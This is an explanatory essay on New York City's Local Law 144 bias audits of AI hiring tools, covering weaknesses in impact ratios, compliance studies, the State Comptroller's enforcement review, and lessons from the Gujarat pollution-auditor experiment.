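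### What a good ratio can hide

An impact ratio doesn't measure whether the tool can identify good employees. A tool that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. An applicant rejected by a useless tool has a reasonable complaint even if the tool rejects men and women at the same rate.

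The required categories are sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, which leaves out disability, age and pregnancy. A video-interview tool that marks people down for pausing will harm applicants who stammer, but its ratios for sex and race could still look excellent.

Pooling hides differences between employers. The city lets an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Here is an invented example:

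| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Pooled | 550 of 1,100 | 520 of 1,100 | 0.95 |

Employer B can publish a ratio of 0.95. Pooling data from two employers can also create a gap that exists at neither. If one advances 60% of its applicants and attracts mostly men, while the other advances 20% and attracts mostly women, a tool that treats both sexes alike will look biased in the combined figures. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for not distinguishing between ratios for single positions and ratios for all the data together.

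Many applicants also decline to state their race or sex. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed 116 bias audits published between July 2023 and November 2024 and found that 83% lacked this information for at least some applicants. To see how much it might matter, they calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have:

selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

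Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and all advanced, the ratio would be about 1.27. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. Under this worst case, 70% of the ratios in the audits that disclosed the number of unknowns could have been below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The city doesn't let auditors guess applicants' race or sex from other data.

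If an employer has too few records, the auditor can use test data, and the city sets no standard for that data. About 16% of the audit reports relied on it. In at least one, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the resulting ratios do not describe the hiring tool.

### A search of 391 employers' websites

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for the audits as an applicant would. Their 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

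Only 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit report and 13 a notice to applicants. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it may not reflect hiring for shops or warehouses. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

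These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might use no hiring software, might have decided the law doesn't cover its software, or might have an audit it prefers not to publish. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The law changed how that employer hires, but nobody knows whether the people who now read those applications are less biased than the software.

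The published results were mostly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues examined more audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings are largely compatible, because the 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 2.3% of ratios are low and scattered at random, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one low ratio. But the law lets auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the reports in the Cornell study omitted 20% of their ratios for this reason. Most of those would have covered Indigenous applicants, so the audits provide the least information about groups with good reason to worry about bias.

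### What auditors say about their clients

People at audit firms interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues gave a gloomier account. Wright and colleagues report that the interviewees thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the result.

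Auditors benefit from the belief that hiring tools need auditing, so their impression of the whole market deserves some caution. Their reports of unpublished audits are more credible, because they describe specific clients and don't make the auditing business look good. In one public case consistent with those reports, an employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and took it down before the students began their search. The employer didn't answer when the researchers asked why, and it may simply have stopped using the tool.

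An employer has an obvious reason to keep a bad audit private, because publishing a ratio of 0.7 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. Failing to publish it risks a fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation. But the employer faces that fine only if the city finds out, so a lawyer could reasonably advise against publishing.

These accounts describe clients withholding results, and they don't show that auditors falsified any figures. An auditor who wants to keep a client has milder options than falsification. The interviewees also worried that the rules are loose enough to allow cherry-picking. An auditor can choose the period, which jobs to combine, and whether to pool data with other employers. Suppose five ways of doing the calculation are defensible, and each has a 30% chance of giving a ratio below 0.8. If the results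 were independent, all five would fall below 0.8 only about once in 400 cases, so a client free to pick the best would almost always have a ratio of at least 0.8 to publish.

The audits vary more than such a simple formula would suggest. Under the law's definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, because it divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. Yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied contained a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had chosen a different comparison group. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed" its tests even when it lacked demographic data for most of the applicants. None of its published audits recorded a failure, which could reflect lenient auditing or clients publishing only the passes.

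### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested whether complaints got through. They made calls to 311, the city's general helpline, about hiring tools. Operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place, and these never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells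 these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

An applicant who reached the right office would still struggle to file a complete complaint. Under the department's guidance, a complaint should include the name and type of the tool, which an applicant is unlikely to know if the employer hasn't given notice of it.

The Comptroller's staff also repeated a review the department had done of 32 companies with published audits. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. The department had a workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it had used neither.

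The 17 violations are potential, not proven. But all 32 companies had published an audit, so they were probably among the more law-abiding. Neither review covered employers that published nothing, and an employer with a bad result would be in that group.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources meant it relied mainly on complaints. The first claim is weak, because an agency that misses most complaints can't infer much from how few it receives. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reading of the audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way to find violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential problems the Comptroller had found.

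### Enforcement and new laws in 2026

That reply may already be out of date. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026, and the mayor has given it more money and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. A new research and analytics division should make it easier to look for violations without waiting for complaints, though neither it nor the new priorities change what an audit has to measure.

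New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees. The study could give the city information that the audits can't, especially if it includes rejected applicants.

Illinois has gone further. According to the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026), changes to the state's Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit its discriminatory use. An Illinois employer therefore can't comply just by publishing a figure.

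Federal policy is moving the other way. Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking disparate-impact law, the part of civil rights law that can make a practice illegal because of its effects, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Weaker federal enforcement might make some employers less afraid to publish a bad ratio, but it would also give them less reason to improve it.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

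Companies in many fields besides hiring pay their own auditors, and the best experiment on this practice comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many polluting plants there must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants usually chose and paid the auditor themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

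The experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual arrangement. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a fixed fee high enough to cover the cost of proper tests.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditor's measurements, and the auditors knew this would happen. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
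- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Independent teams also measured pollution at plants under the usual arrangement, so the researchers could check the auditors' reports against actual emissions. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but Duflo and colleagues found that 59% did. Even if every reported violation was real, the auditors caught only about one violator in eight. Their readings also clustered just below the limit, which honest measurement would be very unlikely to produce.

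Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The plants responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the plants that had polluted most. If emissions followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. The change is modest, but it affects the air that people near the plants breathe. Few of the studies of buyers and their metrics measure the harm itself.

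The plants in the treatment group got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show that auditors lie because their clients pay them. Random assignment kept auditors from winning business by being lenient, central payment kept plants from withholding the fee, and back-checks made it possible that a false reading would be discovered. Any one of these might have produced most of the effect. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of back-checks could still save money by skipping the visit and inventing the readings, and an auditor paid by the plant might report honestly if a second engineer were likely to repeat the measurements soon afterwards.

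To separate the effects of assignment, payment and back-checks, researchers could run a trial with all eight combinations. It needn't be eight times as large, since each comparison could use data from all the plants. If back-checks produced most of the effect, a regulator could leave the market for auditors as it is and spend its money on repeat measurements.

### How much carries over to hiring tools

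New York City could copy the Gujarat arrangement fairly closely. Employers would register their hiring tools and pay a standard fee into a fund. The city would pick the auditor at random, receive the results directly and give a second auditor the raw records from a sample of cases. Employers could no longer hide a bad audit or choose a lenient auditor. The second auditor should catch simple errors. For example, Gerchick and colleagues found that some audits published selection rates that didn't equal the number of people selected divided by the number who had applied.

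Compiling the register would be the hard part. Gujarat's regulator had a list of plants that needed an audit, and plants are difficult to conceal. New York employers can avoid being listed by giving a tool's score slightly less weight. Wright and colleagues suggest defining the covered tools by their purpose, so that any software that scores or ranks applicants would count, however much the employer says it relies on the score. Without such a change, stricter auditing would give employers another reason to declare themselves exempt.

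Back-checks also work best when everyone agrees on what to measure. Two engineers at the same chimney measure the same quantity, so a large gap between their readings usually means that one of them made a mistake or lied. But auditors of the same hiring tool can honestly report different results because they use different cut-offs. In the earlier example with 200 applicants, an auditor using the median would report an impact ratio of 1, another using the employer's actual cut-off would report 0.25, and a back-check would confirm both figures.

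Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who built software for an audit firm to do the required calculations, list the data requirements, the metrics and the impact ratio itself among the law's difficulties in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

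Random assignment would still help where auditors have to use judgment in choosing a method. An auditor with no client to please has less reason to prefer the flattering method, so the choices should stop favouring employers. But auditors would still choose different methods, and an applicant comparing two employers couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the tools or the auditors. The city would have to set the method by rule, for example by requiring the ratio at each employer's real cut-off, separately for each type of job, with a range that allows for missing data.

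Honest reports are also less likely to reduce harm in hiring than in Gujarat, where a regulator could punish plants for exceeding a legal limit on emissions. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a truthful ratio of 0.6 would help applicants only if it led to a lawsuit, embarrassed the employer or persuaded it to change the tool. The experiment is good evidence that the city could get more truthful audits, but much weaker evidence that truthful audits alone would make hiring fairer.

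The law doesn't require an audit to check whether a tool picks good candidates or treats disabled applicants fairly, and more honest auditors wouldn't change that. To check the first, an employer could interview 100 randomly chosen applicants whom the tool favoured and 100 whom it rejected, without telling the interviewers which are which. If they would hire 20 of the first group and 18 of the second, the tool is turning people away without doing much to identify better candidates. To check how a video-interview tool treats disabled applicants, an auditor could have volunteers with and without a stammer give it the same answers, then compare their scores. An employer would have to pay for both tests voluntarily, and a bad result from either could be used as evidence against it in court.
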